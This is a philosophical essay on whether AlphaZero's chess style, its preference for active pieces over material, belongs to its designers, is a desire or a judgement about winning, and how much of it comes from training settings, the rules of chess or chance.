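Horst, in *Symbols, Computation* (2012), finds a further ambiguity in the word "derived". It can describe how a thing came by its meaning, or what it amounts to for the thing to have a meaning at all. Healthy food illustrates the latter. To call fish healthy is to say that eating it contributes to people's health, and the fish on the plate is not itself in good health. In the causal sense, by contrast, a thing gets a property from something else that has the same property. Horst's definition, slightly simplified, is that X has a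 property P derivatively if

1. X has P,
2. something else, Y, also has P, and
3. Y's having P is at least part of the cause of X's having it.

Horst wrote this about meanings, but it also applies to goals, and it requires more than causation. A designer who lacks a goal cannot pass it on in this sense, although the designer may well cause the program to have it.

To say that a system's goal belongs to its designers can therefore mean at least four things:

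- They caused the system to have it.
- Their intentions fix what it is a goal of, and so what counts as success.
- They want the same thing themselves.
- They deserve the credit or the blame for it.

Any one of these can be true of a person when the other three are false. Suppose a couple rent a flat beside a railway line, and their daughter grows up wanting to drive trains. They caused her ambition, but it would be an ambition to drive trains whatever they had in mind. They have no such wish themselves, for her or anyone else, and nobody would praise or blame them for hers.

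Someone's intentions can fix a machine's goal and do nothing more. For example, a clerk at the Panamanian drinks company might pick out the American machine to collect quarter-balboas. On Dennett and Haugeland's account, that choice settles what the machine is for. But the clerk did not make it accept such coins, has no interest in the money, and deserves neither credit nor blame for doing a routine job.

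A shared goal is the easiest connection to find without any others. A stranger in the audience who hopes a chess program will beat the champion shares the program's goal but has no other connection with it.

Someone can also be to blame without meeting any of the other conditions. A caretaker takes over a hall where a predecessor set the thermostat to 26 degrees. The caretaker is supposed to check it but does not, and the empty hall stays at 26 for months. The caretaker did not set that target, has no say in what the numbers on the dial mean, and would hate the waste, but is still to blame for it.

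An argument for one of the four claims therefore does not automatically support the others. Causing a program's goals is especially easy to mistake for fixing what they are. A program would have no goals if nobody had written it, but that does not mean its goals are whatever its programmers had in mind.

### Deep Blue, where all four hold

IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, is about as strong a case as there could be for the view that a program's goals are its programmers'. Its programmers wrote the terms it used to evaluate positions. Suppose one term added 0.3 of a pawn (an invented figure) for a rook on an open file, a column with no pawns on it. The program would then have a strategic preference for such rooks.

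The programmers caused the program's preference for rooks on open files by typing in a bonus for it. Their intentions also determine what the preference is for. If a slip in the code gave the bonus to rooks on certain closed files as well, everyone would call that a bug, but only because the programmers meant something else. The programmers share the preference, at least in the sense that they think rooks belong on open files and want this program to put them there. They are also at fault if the bonus is too large and loses a game. Sayre's description of meanings that programmers impose on a machine from outside fits a hand-coded bonus like this one very well.

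This view fits Deep Blue's moves less well than its preferences. The programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, and they could not foresee what the machine would play once the search had applied their evaluation terms to millions of positions. But they knew what they were telling it to look for, so its preferences can still be theirs. A pocket calculator also gives answers that its maker never worked out, and few people conclude that it has aims of its own.

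### What is different about AlphaZero

The four claims hold about as well for AlphaZero's goal of winning as they do for Deep Blue's. The designers chose the reward, meant it to stand for the result of the game, wanted the program to win and got the credit when it did. The claims fit AlphaZero's preference for activity over material less well. The designers wrote no term for activity, though they caused the preference by building the process that produced it, and they can take credit for a method that produces such good players.

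AlphaZero's preference for activity at the expense of material is hard to reconcile with the view that a program's goals are its programmers'. The designers intended the program to win, but that intention did not include favoring activity, and they had no other intention that could determine what the preference is for.

This difficulty arises because nobody decided what any parameter in AlphaZero's network would be a weight for. AlphaZero's strength does not create it, since Deep Blue was also stronger than its makers. Learning by itself does not create it either. Automatic tuning set some of the weights in the older Stockfish, so nobody chose those exact numbers, but people had already decided which number would be the weight for mobility.

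Under Horst's definition, AlphaZero's preference cannot derive from its designers' preferences if they did not share it, even though they caused it. If one of them happened to like active chess, AlphaZero's preference still would not derive from that designer's, because the designer's liking played no part in the training.

Someone can want a program to win without wanting everything that winning takes. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a man who hopes his sister will marry Jones and does not know that Jones is the Mad Strangler. It does not follow that he hopes she will marry the Mad Strangler. Similarly, DeepMind's designers could want AlphaZero to find winning moves without wanting sacrifices for activity, even if many winning moves are such sacrifices. Dennett and Haugeland allow that in another sense the man does hope his sister will marry the Strangler. In that sense the designers did want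 AlphaZero's sacrifices, but they equally wanted every other feature of winning play, including any that nobody has noticed yet. The inherited view can be true in this sense, but only if the designers count as having wanted a great deal that they had never thought of.

The designers supplied an indirect standard for judging AlphaZero's preference for activity. Deep Blue's bonus for open files can be wrong because it doesn't match what the programmers meant or because it makes the program lose games. Nobody meant anything by AlphaZero's preference, so it can be wrong only if it loses games that another preference would have won or drawn.

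## Whether a style is a desire or a judgement about what wins

AlphaZero's preference for active pieces can be wrong only if it leads to lost games, and it would be odd for a desire to be wrong in that way. A person who likes sweet wine is not mistaken if dry wine wins more prizes, though they may well be if they predicted that the sweet wine would win. If AlphaZero's preference is like that prediction, it may be just an opinion about how to win, and there may be no desire for active pieces that could belong to the designers or to anyone else.

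### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Suppose a host draws a plan of where the wedding guests should sit, and a photographer sketches where they are sitting. The two drawings may look alike, but if an uncle takes the wrong chair, the photographer has to correct the sketch, whereas the host has to move the uncle. A belief is like the sketch and a desire is like the plan.

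The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports little agreement on what this difference between beliefs and desires literally amounts to. On one proposal, beliefs ought to match the world, while the world ought to match desires. On another, the difference is causal, in that the world tends to produce true beliefs and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* distinguishes them by function, with beliefs serving to represent the world accurately and desires to change it. The causal version is the easiest to apply to a program, because one can check whether the program's state or the world changes when the two don't match.

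A final goal is something a person pursues for itself, and an instrumental preference is a preference for something because it leads to a final goal. A person can want the same thing in both ways, as when a father wants his child to be well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. A merely instrumental preference depends on the belief that the thing leads to the goal, so someone who carries an umbrella only to stay dry should stop wanting it on learning that it leaks.

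### The case for a single goal

On the deflationary reading, AlphaZero has at most one final goal, winning, and its preference for active pieces is an estimate of what wins. The value output fits this description well, because training adjusts it to match results, raising it after a win and lowering it after a loss.

"Winning" is slightly loose, since the value output estimates an average result in which a draw counts as halfway between a win and a loss. The reward depends only on the result, so a win in 130 moves gets the same reward as a win in 30, and in Go a win by half a point gets the same reward as a win by fifty. AlphaZero therefore has no reason to protect a large lead in points if a small one is equally safe, whereas a player who wanted territory for its own sake would protect it.

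One difficulty is that AlphaZero's search favours moves with high average values, so a high value estimate for a position helps to bring that position about, as a desire would. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) holds that to desire something is for one's reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. If that theory applies to AlphaZero, a high estimate for active positions is a desire for them, and the contrast between desire and judgement disappears.

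On the usual view, a belief guides action only in combination with a desire. A sign pointing to the museum guides only people who want to go there. In AlphaZero, the search code contains the instruction to favour high values and the network supplies the estimates, so a programmer could change the instruction without changing the estimates.

### Jebari and Lundborg on where desires come from

A general theory of desire leads Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, to a similar picture of AlphaZero. They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations, since a better map helps a traveller but does not supply somewhere to go. They are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to any system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. A system desires something, by their definition, if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring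 that thing about. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experience can reinforce beliefs but not desires. One can look out of the window to check whether it is raining, but no observation can make one want rain unless one already has some desire connected with rain.
2. A system can therefore get new desires only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
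3. A desire derived from another desire can direct behaviour in fewer situations than the original.
4. So a system whose desires are all about chess cannot, by itself, acquire desires about anything else.

AlphaZero is their main example. From the desire to get the pieces into a winning position it can derive the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but the desire for that pawn move could never produce the desire to win. Jebari and Lundborg want to show that a narrow system will not suddenly turn into a general agent. Applied to style, their premises place the preference for activity somewhere between winning and a particular move, so that any desire in it comes from the desire to win. (Whether it would then also belong to whoever supplied that desire is a separate matter.)

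Jebari and Lundborg's first premise seems too strong, at least for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Timothy Schroeder's account, on which a young child who wants food and a dry bottom finds that its mother's presence tends to come with both, and so comes to want her presence for its own sake. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the child's earlier desires reinforced the new one. That is true, but a desire can be caused by earlier ones without being a means to satisfying them. The child may still want its mother after someone else takes over the feeding.

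The philosopher Peter Railton goes further and makes learning part of desire. On his account, as *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) describes it, a desire includes expectations about its object and weakens if experience does not meet them. Someone might want to try an exotic fruit, expecting a new and pleasant taste, and lose interest after a bite. According to the post, this person wanted the taste, and the fruit only as a means to it. This objection works for the fruit and supports Jebari and Lundborg, but it does not apply to the child.

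AlphaZero's training partly resembles the child's learning. Training can make a move that leads to active pieces more probable because the move's estimated value is high, even if AlphaZero goes on to lose the game. In effect, the estimate serves as a reward for the policy output. Game results correct bad estimates, but only while training continues.

The second premise makes first desires hard to explain. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, a response on the Alignment Forum, asks how a system could get its first desire in any area if every desire had to come from an earlier one. It answers that training can produce desires by modifying the system, as when a network with no desires learns to play the video game StarCraft and ends up wanting to win. Jebari and Lundborg can accept this by counting training as an outside influence.

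But the argument depends on whether training counts as part of the agent. If AlphaZero is just the network and the search, then training is an outside influence, and the argument allows for it to produce a final goal of having active pieces. If AlphaZero includes its training procedure, then it acquired all its preferences by learning from its own games. The argument works only if training is part of the agent when it produces beliefs and outside the agent when it produces desires, even though a single procedure adjusted the whole network.

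The third premise is true of the pawn move but not of all derived desires. A boy who wants a bicycle may come to want money, which can direct his behaviour in far more situations. If he wants it only for the bicycle, he will lose interest in it once he has the bicycle, and Jebari and Lundborg are right about him, but if he goes on saving, they are wrong. The corresponding test for AlphaZero is whether it would still prefer activity if it lost the goal of winning.

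### A thought experiment: reversing the search

Someone could freeze the finished AlphaZero's network and change only how the search picks moves on AlphaZero's own turns. The search would then favour low values, choosing the move with the largest −Q + U instead of Q + U. The opponent, both in the search and on the board, would still try to win.

The invented position used earlier can show what would happen if we add a fourth move, D, that loses the queen for nothing. The calculation leaves out exploration noise and holds the average values fixed, although they would shift in a real search.

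| | A: wins a pawn | B: gives up a pawn for activity | C: quiet retreat | D: loses the queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy output | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Average value Q | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| Visits after 800 reversed simulations | 190 | 10 | 400 | 200 |
| Visits after 1,200 reversed simulations | 190 | 10 | 400 | 600 |

Move B has the highest value, so the reversed search rarely tries it. The estimate that used to favour active moves now counts against them. D is by far the best way to lose, but the policy output gives it so little probability that the search doesn't try it until about 600 simulations have run. Every later simulation goes to D, which overtakes C at about 1,000. With only 800 simulations, the program would play C, the quiet retreat, instead of D, which loses the queen.

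The deflationary reading easily explains the evaluations. The same knowledge can serve opposite goals, as when a burglar uses a locksmith's knowledge of which locks are good. If active pieces were a final goal, we would expect the reversed program to keep its pieces active while losing, where it could, but the value output gives it no such tendency.

This doesn't settle the question, because the change would also reverse any desire that the value output contained. Rewiring a hungry animal to avoid whatever it had craved wouldn't show that its hunger had been a belief about food. But AlphaZero's estimates, unlike cravings, can still be checked for accuracy after the reversal. If the network gives a position a value of 0.9, we can restore the normal search, play the position out many times and see whether AlphaZero usually wins.

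The reversed program's estimates no longer predict the results of its own games, because they are forecasts for games in which both sides try to win, and this program would throw away a position it rates at 0.9. They are still sound judgements about the positions. On Pober's theory, the program would desire exactly the positions it avoids. That is a strange result, although Pober might say that the reversal had broken the reward system.

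The policy output looks more like a habit. It still proposes moves that a player trying to win would make, much as a grandmaster bribed to lose might be slow to notice the worst move on the board. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, a post about DeepMind's earlier Go program, draws the same contrast. It describes the value network as estimating expected utility and the policy network as an "adaptation executor" that matches patterns without trying to achieve anything.

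A comment on the post points out that in later programs the policy output learns which moves the search should examine at length. That makes it a judgement too, and the reversal makes this judgement wrong, because the search should now examine D at length but doesn't. The policy output can therefore be both a habit and an outdated judgement. If training resumed with the reversed search, the policy output would gradually learn to favour the losing moves, because it is trained to match whatever the search chooses.

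So the preference for activity disappears at once from the part of AlphaZero that compares outcomes, as an instrumental preference should. Any such preference in the policy output lingers, but it is hardly a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who tends to stutter but does not therefore desire to stutter. This is why philosophers usually require a desire to work through beliefs about how to get the thing desired, as Jebari and Lundborg's definition does. The policy output assigns probabilities to moves without comparing where they lead.

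### Two moves of equal value

A judgement about winning cannot explain a choice between moves that the system values equally. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw and another to a wild position that each side is equally likely to win. Both moves have a value of 0. A player who always chose the wild position would have a recognisable style that estimates of the average result could not explain.

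What happens in AlphaZero follows from a result by Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They show that the proportions of visits approximate the list y that maximises

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far y departs from the policy output p. In effect, the search maximises value minus a penalty for departing from its habits. The weight of the penalty is λ = k√T / (M + T), for M legal moves and T visits, so it shrinks as the search goes on. The solution is

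y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the proportions add up to 1. As *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out, these are essentially the proportions at which every move has the same score in the search.

If two moves have the same Q, the ratio of their visits equals the ratio of their probabilities in p, because λ and α cancel out. More search reduces the influence of p when the Q values differ, but not when they are equal. In matches AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so if p favoured one of two tied moves by 51 to 49, AlphaZero would play that move every time.

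Exact ties must be rare, but near ties behave similarly. If only two moves are legal and the policy output gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the second needs an average value about 0.018 higher to be visited as often as the first after 800 simulations. After 80,000 simulations, it needs a value only about 0.004 higher.

Better judgement would not remove the problem. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) states that tree search of this kind converges on the result of perfect play if it runs long enough. Most experts believe perfect play in chess leads to a draw. A perfect judge would therefore rate many moves at exactly 0 and would have to choose between them on other grounds. AlphaZero rates such moves differently because its estimates reflect games between imperfect players, in which some drawn positions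 are easier to win than others.

When AlphaZero rates two moves as equally good, its preference for one may be an old judgement, learned from similar positions in which the favoured move was better. The preference may also be an accident of training, since runs from different seeds can settle on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening. Neither explanation would make it a desire for active pieces. The case for a desire would be stronger if the policy output favoured active pieces across many tied positions and in many different ways, which researchers could test by measuring the expected change in activity. Such a test might find the opposite, because in the Leela puzzles the policy output often ranked a quiet move first when the value output favoured a sacrifice.

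The deflationary reading therefore has to allow for habits as well as estimates. Designers can also turn such habits into a goal. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a search that is penalized for departing from a policy learned from human games. Staying close to that policy is desirable in itself when a program is meant to play like a person. In AlphaZero, the same penalty only helps the search find good moves.

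### Whether winning is a goal for the program

The deflationary reading attributes "at most one goal" to AlphaZero because even winning might exist only in the training signal. AlphaZero receives no reward during a match. Winning is then represented only in the value output and in the search rules, which count a checkmate as a win whatever the network predicts. Those rules are the closest thing in AlphaZero to a written goal, but in the opening hardly any lines reach the end of the game, so the search depends almost entirely on estimates.

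DeepMind's later program MuZero learned chess without being given the rules, and it searches without the written goal. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that its search treats finished positions like any others and always uses the network's value. MuZero still matched AlphaZero's strength, so strong play does not require the search to mark victories explicitly. AlphaZero's policy output can even play respectable chess alone, choosing moves without using any estimate of winning.

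With its search on, AlphaZero compares the expected results of different moves and changes its choice when those results change. That seems enough for a desire to reach winning positions under Jebari and Lundborg's definition. It is not a desire to win chess matches in general, because, as they observe, a system with that desire and suitable beliefs would try to persuade people to play against it.

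They are stricter about simpler machines, saying that a thermostat has no desire about the room's temperature, only a desire to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading. By that standard, AlphaZero might desire only to play the most visited move. The Alignment Forum reply expresses a preference for not attributing goals to devices like robot vacuum cleaners at all. Unlike both devices, AlphaZero looks ahead to where its actions would lead, which is a reason to describe its goal in terms of results.

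Part of AlphaZero's goal of winning is written in rules that a programmer can find and replace. In chess, a player who has no legal move but is not in check is stalemated, and the game is a draw. Suppose someone edited the rules in AlphaZero's search so that stalemating the opponent counted as a win. AlphaZero would start playing for stalemate as soon as its search could reach one, even though its network still valued stalemates as draws. MuZero's search has no such rule to edit, so it would keep playing for checkmate until someone retrained it. In MuZero, the goal of winning is as hard to locate as a preference for active pieces.

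## How much of the style comes from the designers' settings, from chess and from chance

AlphaZero's preference for active pieces could come from the designers' settings, the game of chess or chance events in training. One way to separate these influences is to change one, keep the others fixed, train AlphaZero again and see whether it plays differently. Researchers have run several experiments of this kind, though usually not to explain this preference.

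Such experiments can show that a factor affects the style, but not what share of the style it accounts for. A cake needs both eggs and an oven, so nobody can say what percentage of it is due to the oven. A factor may also matter more to some parts of the style than to others.

### Four runs and two replies

A seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, including the network's initial parameters. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same rules, reward and settings, so a lasting difference between them comes from chance.

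McGrath and colleagues compared four such runs in the Ruy Lopez (1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bb5), where White's bishop has just attacked a black knight. Black can push a pawn to a6 to chase the bishop away, or bring out the other knight to f6, the Berlin Defence. The table gives the policy output's probabilities after a million training steps, before any search.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
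|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two runs strongly favour the Berlin and two strongly favour a6. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies and are not surprised that the runs split. A year earlier, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had written in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin. That preference now looks specific to the network they trained, and with another seed they might have reported a strong preference for a6. Any habit that players have noticed in the games of a single network may likewise be specific to that network.

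Run 1's probabilities of 89% for a6 and 5% for the other move could reflect only a tiny difference in value. If a run assigned the two moves exactly equal values, the exploration noise would slowly even out their probabilities, because it falls, on average, equally on all 30 legal moves. But according to the formula for visits in the previous section, an average value about 0.006 higher for a6, on a scale from −1 to +1, would be enough to keep the probabilities where they are in a search of 800 simulations. So a small chance difference early in training could lead to lasting probabilities that look like a strong preference.

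The runs are much more alike in the concepts they represent. When McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second run, human chess concepts became readable at much the same stage of training and in much the same layers. But two networks can represent the same concepts and weigh them differently. To find out whether chance affects the preference for activity, one would have to fit the weights of material and mobility in the value output separately for each run and compare them.

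There is some evidence that chance affects more than the choice of opening. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) found that runs from different seeds together solved more chess puzzles than a single run did, which suggests that each run has its own weaknesses.

### Changing the rules

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, using the same training settings each time. Each variant changed one rule, for example by forbidding castling or by letting pawns move sideways. They used 10,000 fast games of each variant to estimate what each piece was worth in pawns. Their method was much the same regression on piece numbers that McGrath and colleagues used later, but they fitted it to game results instead of the value output.

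| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In the chess variant where pawns can move sideways, AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns. This is a fair trade in that variant, where a knight is worth less than two pawns, although it would count as a sacrifice in ordinary chess. The pawn's extra moves make it more valuable relative to the other pieces.

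This bears on Kasparov's remark that AlphaZero puts activity above material. If the worth of a piece depends so heavily on how it can move, then the usual point values are roughly averages of what each piece achieves over many positions. A player who gives up material for activity is judging the pieces by what they can do in the current position rather than by those averages. How often that is a good idea depends on the rules of chess, which DeepMind did not choose.

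Changing the rules also changed the openings. When pawns could move only one square at a time, the policy output put 60% of its probability on four first moves (c3, d3, e3 and h3) that together got 13% in ordinary chess. Without castling, the main line of the Berlin Defence disappears, because White's usual next move is to castle.

Of the nine changes, counting stalemate as a win comes closest to changing only the reward. The legal moves stay the same, but a player who forces stalemate gets +1 instead of 0. Kramnik, who studied the games, found little effect on the opening and middlegame and thought the change mattered mostly in certain endgames. Of the games that had a winner, 37.2% ended in stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues consider that figure inflated, because AlphaZero would often stalemate an opponent it could have checkmated.

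They also measured how far each variant's openings departed from those of ordinary chess over the first twenty moves, counting both sides. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the search formula in the previous section. The divergence from ordinary chess was 2.59 for the stalemate variant and 24.23 for the variant with sideways pawns.

The differences between the four runs help show how much of these figures could be chance. On the same measure, runs 1 and 2 differ by about 3.2 in their replies to the Ruy Lopez alone. A comparison of whole openings would weight that difference by how often games reach the position, but other positions would add their own differences. Some or all of the stalemate variant's 2.59 could therefore be chance. The figure for sideways pawns is far too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Training several seeds on each variant would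 show whether chance explains the stalemate variant's figure, and whether it also explains the rook's drop from 5.63 to 4.76 in that variant.

### What a draw is worth

To see how the designers' choice of reward for a draw could affect style, suppose that a player can choose between a safe line and a sharp one, with these invented chances:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw scores 0 | Value if a draw scores −1 |
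|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe line | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.05 | −0.80 |
| Sharp line | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.05 | −0.30 |

Under the standard reward, the safe line is worth 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 and the sharp line 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, so AlphaZero has no reason to prefer either. If a draw counts as a loss, the safe line is worth 0.10 − 0.85 − 0.05 = −0.80 and the sharp line 0.35 − 0.35 − 0.30 = −0.30, so the sharp line is clearly better.

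A smaller penalty for a draw would still favour the sharp line. If a draw scores d, the safe line is worth 0.05 + 0.85d and the sharp line 0.05 + 0.35d. The sharp line therefore leads by −0.5d, which makes it better if d is negative and worse if d is positive. Even a draw score of −0.04 would give it a lead of 0.02, which in a search of 800 simulations is enough to outweigh a policy output that favours the safe line by 0.6 to 0.4. This assumes that the chances of each result stay the same, but retraining with a new draw score would alter them by changing how both sides play.

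Lowering the draw score for White would make AlphaZero bold with White but cautious with Black, because its search treats one side's gain as the other's loss. If White loses a full point for a draw, Black gains one, so White should look for sharp positions and Black for dull ones. Human players call this arrangement Armageddon, a deciding game that Black wins if it is drawn.

Leela's developers have tried it, but first they needed a network that could tell the two lines apart, which AlphaZero's single value output cannot do. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, as the developers explain in *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). Two drawn games from a match against Stockfish show the difference. In one, Stockfish rated the position as exactly equal from move 22 onwards, while Leela put the chance of a draw below one half until about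 move 50. In the other, Leela predicted a draw almost from the beginning.

In March 2020 the developers added a setting for the value of a draw and also ran a test in which Leela trained only on Armageddon games. According to *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), the setting had no big effect on Leela's choice of openings, and its Armageddon results suffered because White has so little chance of beating a strong modern program from the starting position. The worked example shows how the reward could make a player bold, but it assumes that a sharp line with no drawbacks is available, which may rarely be true in the opening.

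A later setting, called contempt, seems to do more. The user enters how much weaker the opponent is, and Leela adjusts its predicted chances of winning, drawing and losing during the search. Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, explains that Leela then sharpens its play to suit the difference in rating. Leela's developers warn that high values of a related setting lead to overambitious play. They also advise searching at least 10,000 positions, because contempt does not change the policy output, which is the network's initial preference among moves. The same trained network can play more quietly or more sharply depending on a few numbers the user enters, if the search is long enough to override that initial preference.

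### Drifting in won positions

Near ties between moves are common in completely won positions because AlphaZero's reward doesn't depend on how quickly it wins. A dozen moves may have values close to 1, so the choice depends on which moves it learned to favor in training and on tiny errors in the estimates.

In one of the chess variants that Tomašev and colleagues tested, players can capture their own pieces. About 1% of AlphaZero's self-captures removed its own queen, mostly for no purpose in positions it was already winning. The researchers attributed this to the lack of any incentive to win quickly.

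Leela had the same trait. A user in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* reported that Leela gave pieces away for nothing in winning endgames until the fifty-move rule came close. This rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela then played well and won, which looked to the user like torturing the opponent.

*TCEC S17 SUper FInal report* (glbchess64, 2020), which covers Leela's match with Stockfish, says most people thought Leela preferred grinding opponents down to going for the quickest mate. Perhaps because of this habit, Leela sometimes failed to win a won game by allowing Stockfish perpetual check, but it still won the match 52.5 to 47.5.

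An earlier episode shows how a setting can even produce sacrifices. In 2018 Leela's developers connected it to tables of solved endgames, but at first only to the part that records whether a position is won, not the part that helps to win it. In *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), they describe how Leela, with seven pieces on the board, might estimate its winning chances at 99%, then give up a piece to reach a six-piece position that the tables listed as won, which counted as 100%. After that it had to win without much help from the tables, and sometimes it could not. The difference of one percentage point between Leela's estimate and the table's result caused a sacrifice that might have looked daring to someone watching.

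To stop the drifting, the developers gave Leela another output, which predicts how many moves remain in the game. They hoped that the search would use it to win in fewer moves, and that training on the resulting games would teach the network to stop shuffling its pieces even when the search ignored the new output (*Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). Karlson Pfannschmidt, who helped to train an early network with this output, wrote in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* that with the right settings it favours the quickest win and will most likely shuffle much less. Haque (2021) points out that the original AlphaZero had neither this output nor separate estimates of the chances of winning, drawing and losing.

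A noticeable part of Leela's style therefore came from something its designers had left out, and they expected that adding one quantity would remove most of it. This does not show that the preference for activity has a similar origin. Leela drifts when the result is hardly at stake, so training does little to correct the drifting. But a sacrifice in a balanced position can decide the game, and when it fails, training corrects the estimates that led to it.

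### Rewarding players for being different

The researchers at DeepMind chose AlphaZero's settings for strength. McGrath and colleagues say they used the settings that produced the strongest version in a search over many, and they did not examine settings that led to much weaker play. Such a search can influence style even if nobody intends it to. If some combination of settings had produced timid players that lost more often, the search would have discarded it. But choosing for strength determines the style only if just one style can reach that strength.

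Zahavy and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that tests this. It is a team of ten players who share one network, and an extra input tells the network which player it is. Player 0 receives the ordinary reward. The others receive a mixture of the ordinary reward and a bonus for playing differently from their teammates:

bonus = (1 − (D/L)³) · φ · (ψ − ψ′)

φ is a list of numbers describing the piece positions and castling rights after a move. ψ is the average of φ over the player's own games, and ψ′ is the same average for the most similar teammate. D is the distance between ψ and ψ′, and L is a target distance that the researchers set. The product φ · (ψ − ψ′) is large when the position is typical of this player and untypical of the teammate.

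The first factor keeps the two players from becoming too similar or too different. At half the target distance it is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, so the bonus pushes the players apart. At the target distance it is zero, so the player can concentrate on winning. At twice the target distance it is 1 − 8 = −7, so the bonus pulls the players back together. The formula has no term for any particular opening, square or plan.

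The players developed different habits. One favoured putting a bishop on the long diagonal behind a pawn on g3. Another castled late, and occasionally on the queen's side. In eight popular openings they chose a range of moves, all of which grandmasters play, although some are rare.

This varied team trained on as many games in total as a single AlphaZero, yet its best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Choosing between the players according to their search results raised the advantage to 50 points, or a score of about 57% against AlphaZero. This further gain means players with different habits were each the best at something, and Zahavy and colleagues found that they specialised in different openings.

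Over 3,233 opening positions, the team's players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each ran 400 simulations, the number used in training. With 100,000 simulations they agreed more, and the average fell to 1.65. One would expect this if some moves are better because of chess itself and the other choices come down to habit. With a single simulation, which means following the policy output, the average was 1.26. The players' differences must therefore come mostly from the values that guide their searches, which include the learned bonus.

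None of this establishes how far the preference for activity can vary. The bonus depends on where the pieces stand, and two players can keep their pieces on different squares while giving activity the same value in material. A bonus based on how much material each player would give up for activity would directly test how far the preference can vary.

### Whether the style reflects the truth

Kasparov gives chess most of the credit when he writes that AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth". The claim could mean that AlphaZero's preferences match perfect play, or more modestly that they reflect what wins games rather than a programmer's opinions.

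The comparison of seeds rules out the first reading. If both replies to the Ruy Lopez hold the draw, a perfect player has no reason to prefer one. Run 1's preference for a6 is then consistent with the truth about chess but doesn't reflect it. The same is true of many of the habits of the players in Zahavy's team.

The modest reading has more in its favour, and the Berlin Defence provides an example. Kramnik, whom Tomašev and colleagues quote, recalls that chess programs of the 1990s rated the resulting endgame about a pawn better for White. He trusted his own judgement and used the defence successfully against Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. Modern programs rate most of the resulting positions as equal. The older programs applied general rules that people had written, and those rules did not suit this endgame. Two of the four AlphaZero runs came to favour the defence without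 human advice.

AlphaZero's judgement is reliable mainly in the kinds of positions that its training games reach. Kasparov expected such systems to miss exceptions to their rules. Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on puzzles that people had composed or collected to fool computers, including fortresses, in which a player with much less material cannot be beaten. Even with a million simulations per position, a version of AlphaZero from a shorter training run solved only about 12% of one set and 4% of another.

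The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It now solved 76% of the first set and 96% of the second, and after further changes that made it explore more, 94% and 100%. AlphaZero had therefore failed earlier because it had never practised such positions, not because of the network's size or the learning method. What it learned did not carry over very far. After training on part of the second set, it solved 88% of the rest, but after training on one well-known fortress puzzle and its variations, it solved only 12% of the puzzles based on a different one.

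AlphaZero's preferences help determine which positions it practises. If it underrates a certain kind of position, it rarely enters one and so gets few chances to correct the mistake. Exploration noise reduces this effect but does not remove it. A stylistic preference can therefore persist even if it is wrong, because self-play rarely tests it.

Go provides the most striking evidence of this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by self-play. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was a poor Go player by ordinary standards. Its main trick was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a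 computer's help.

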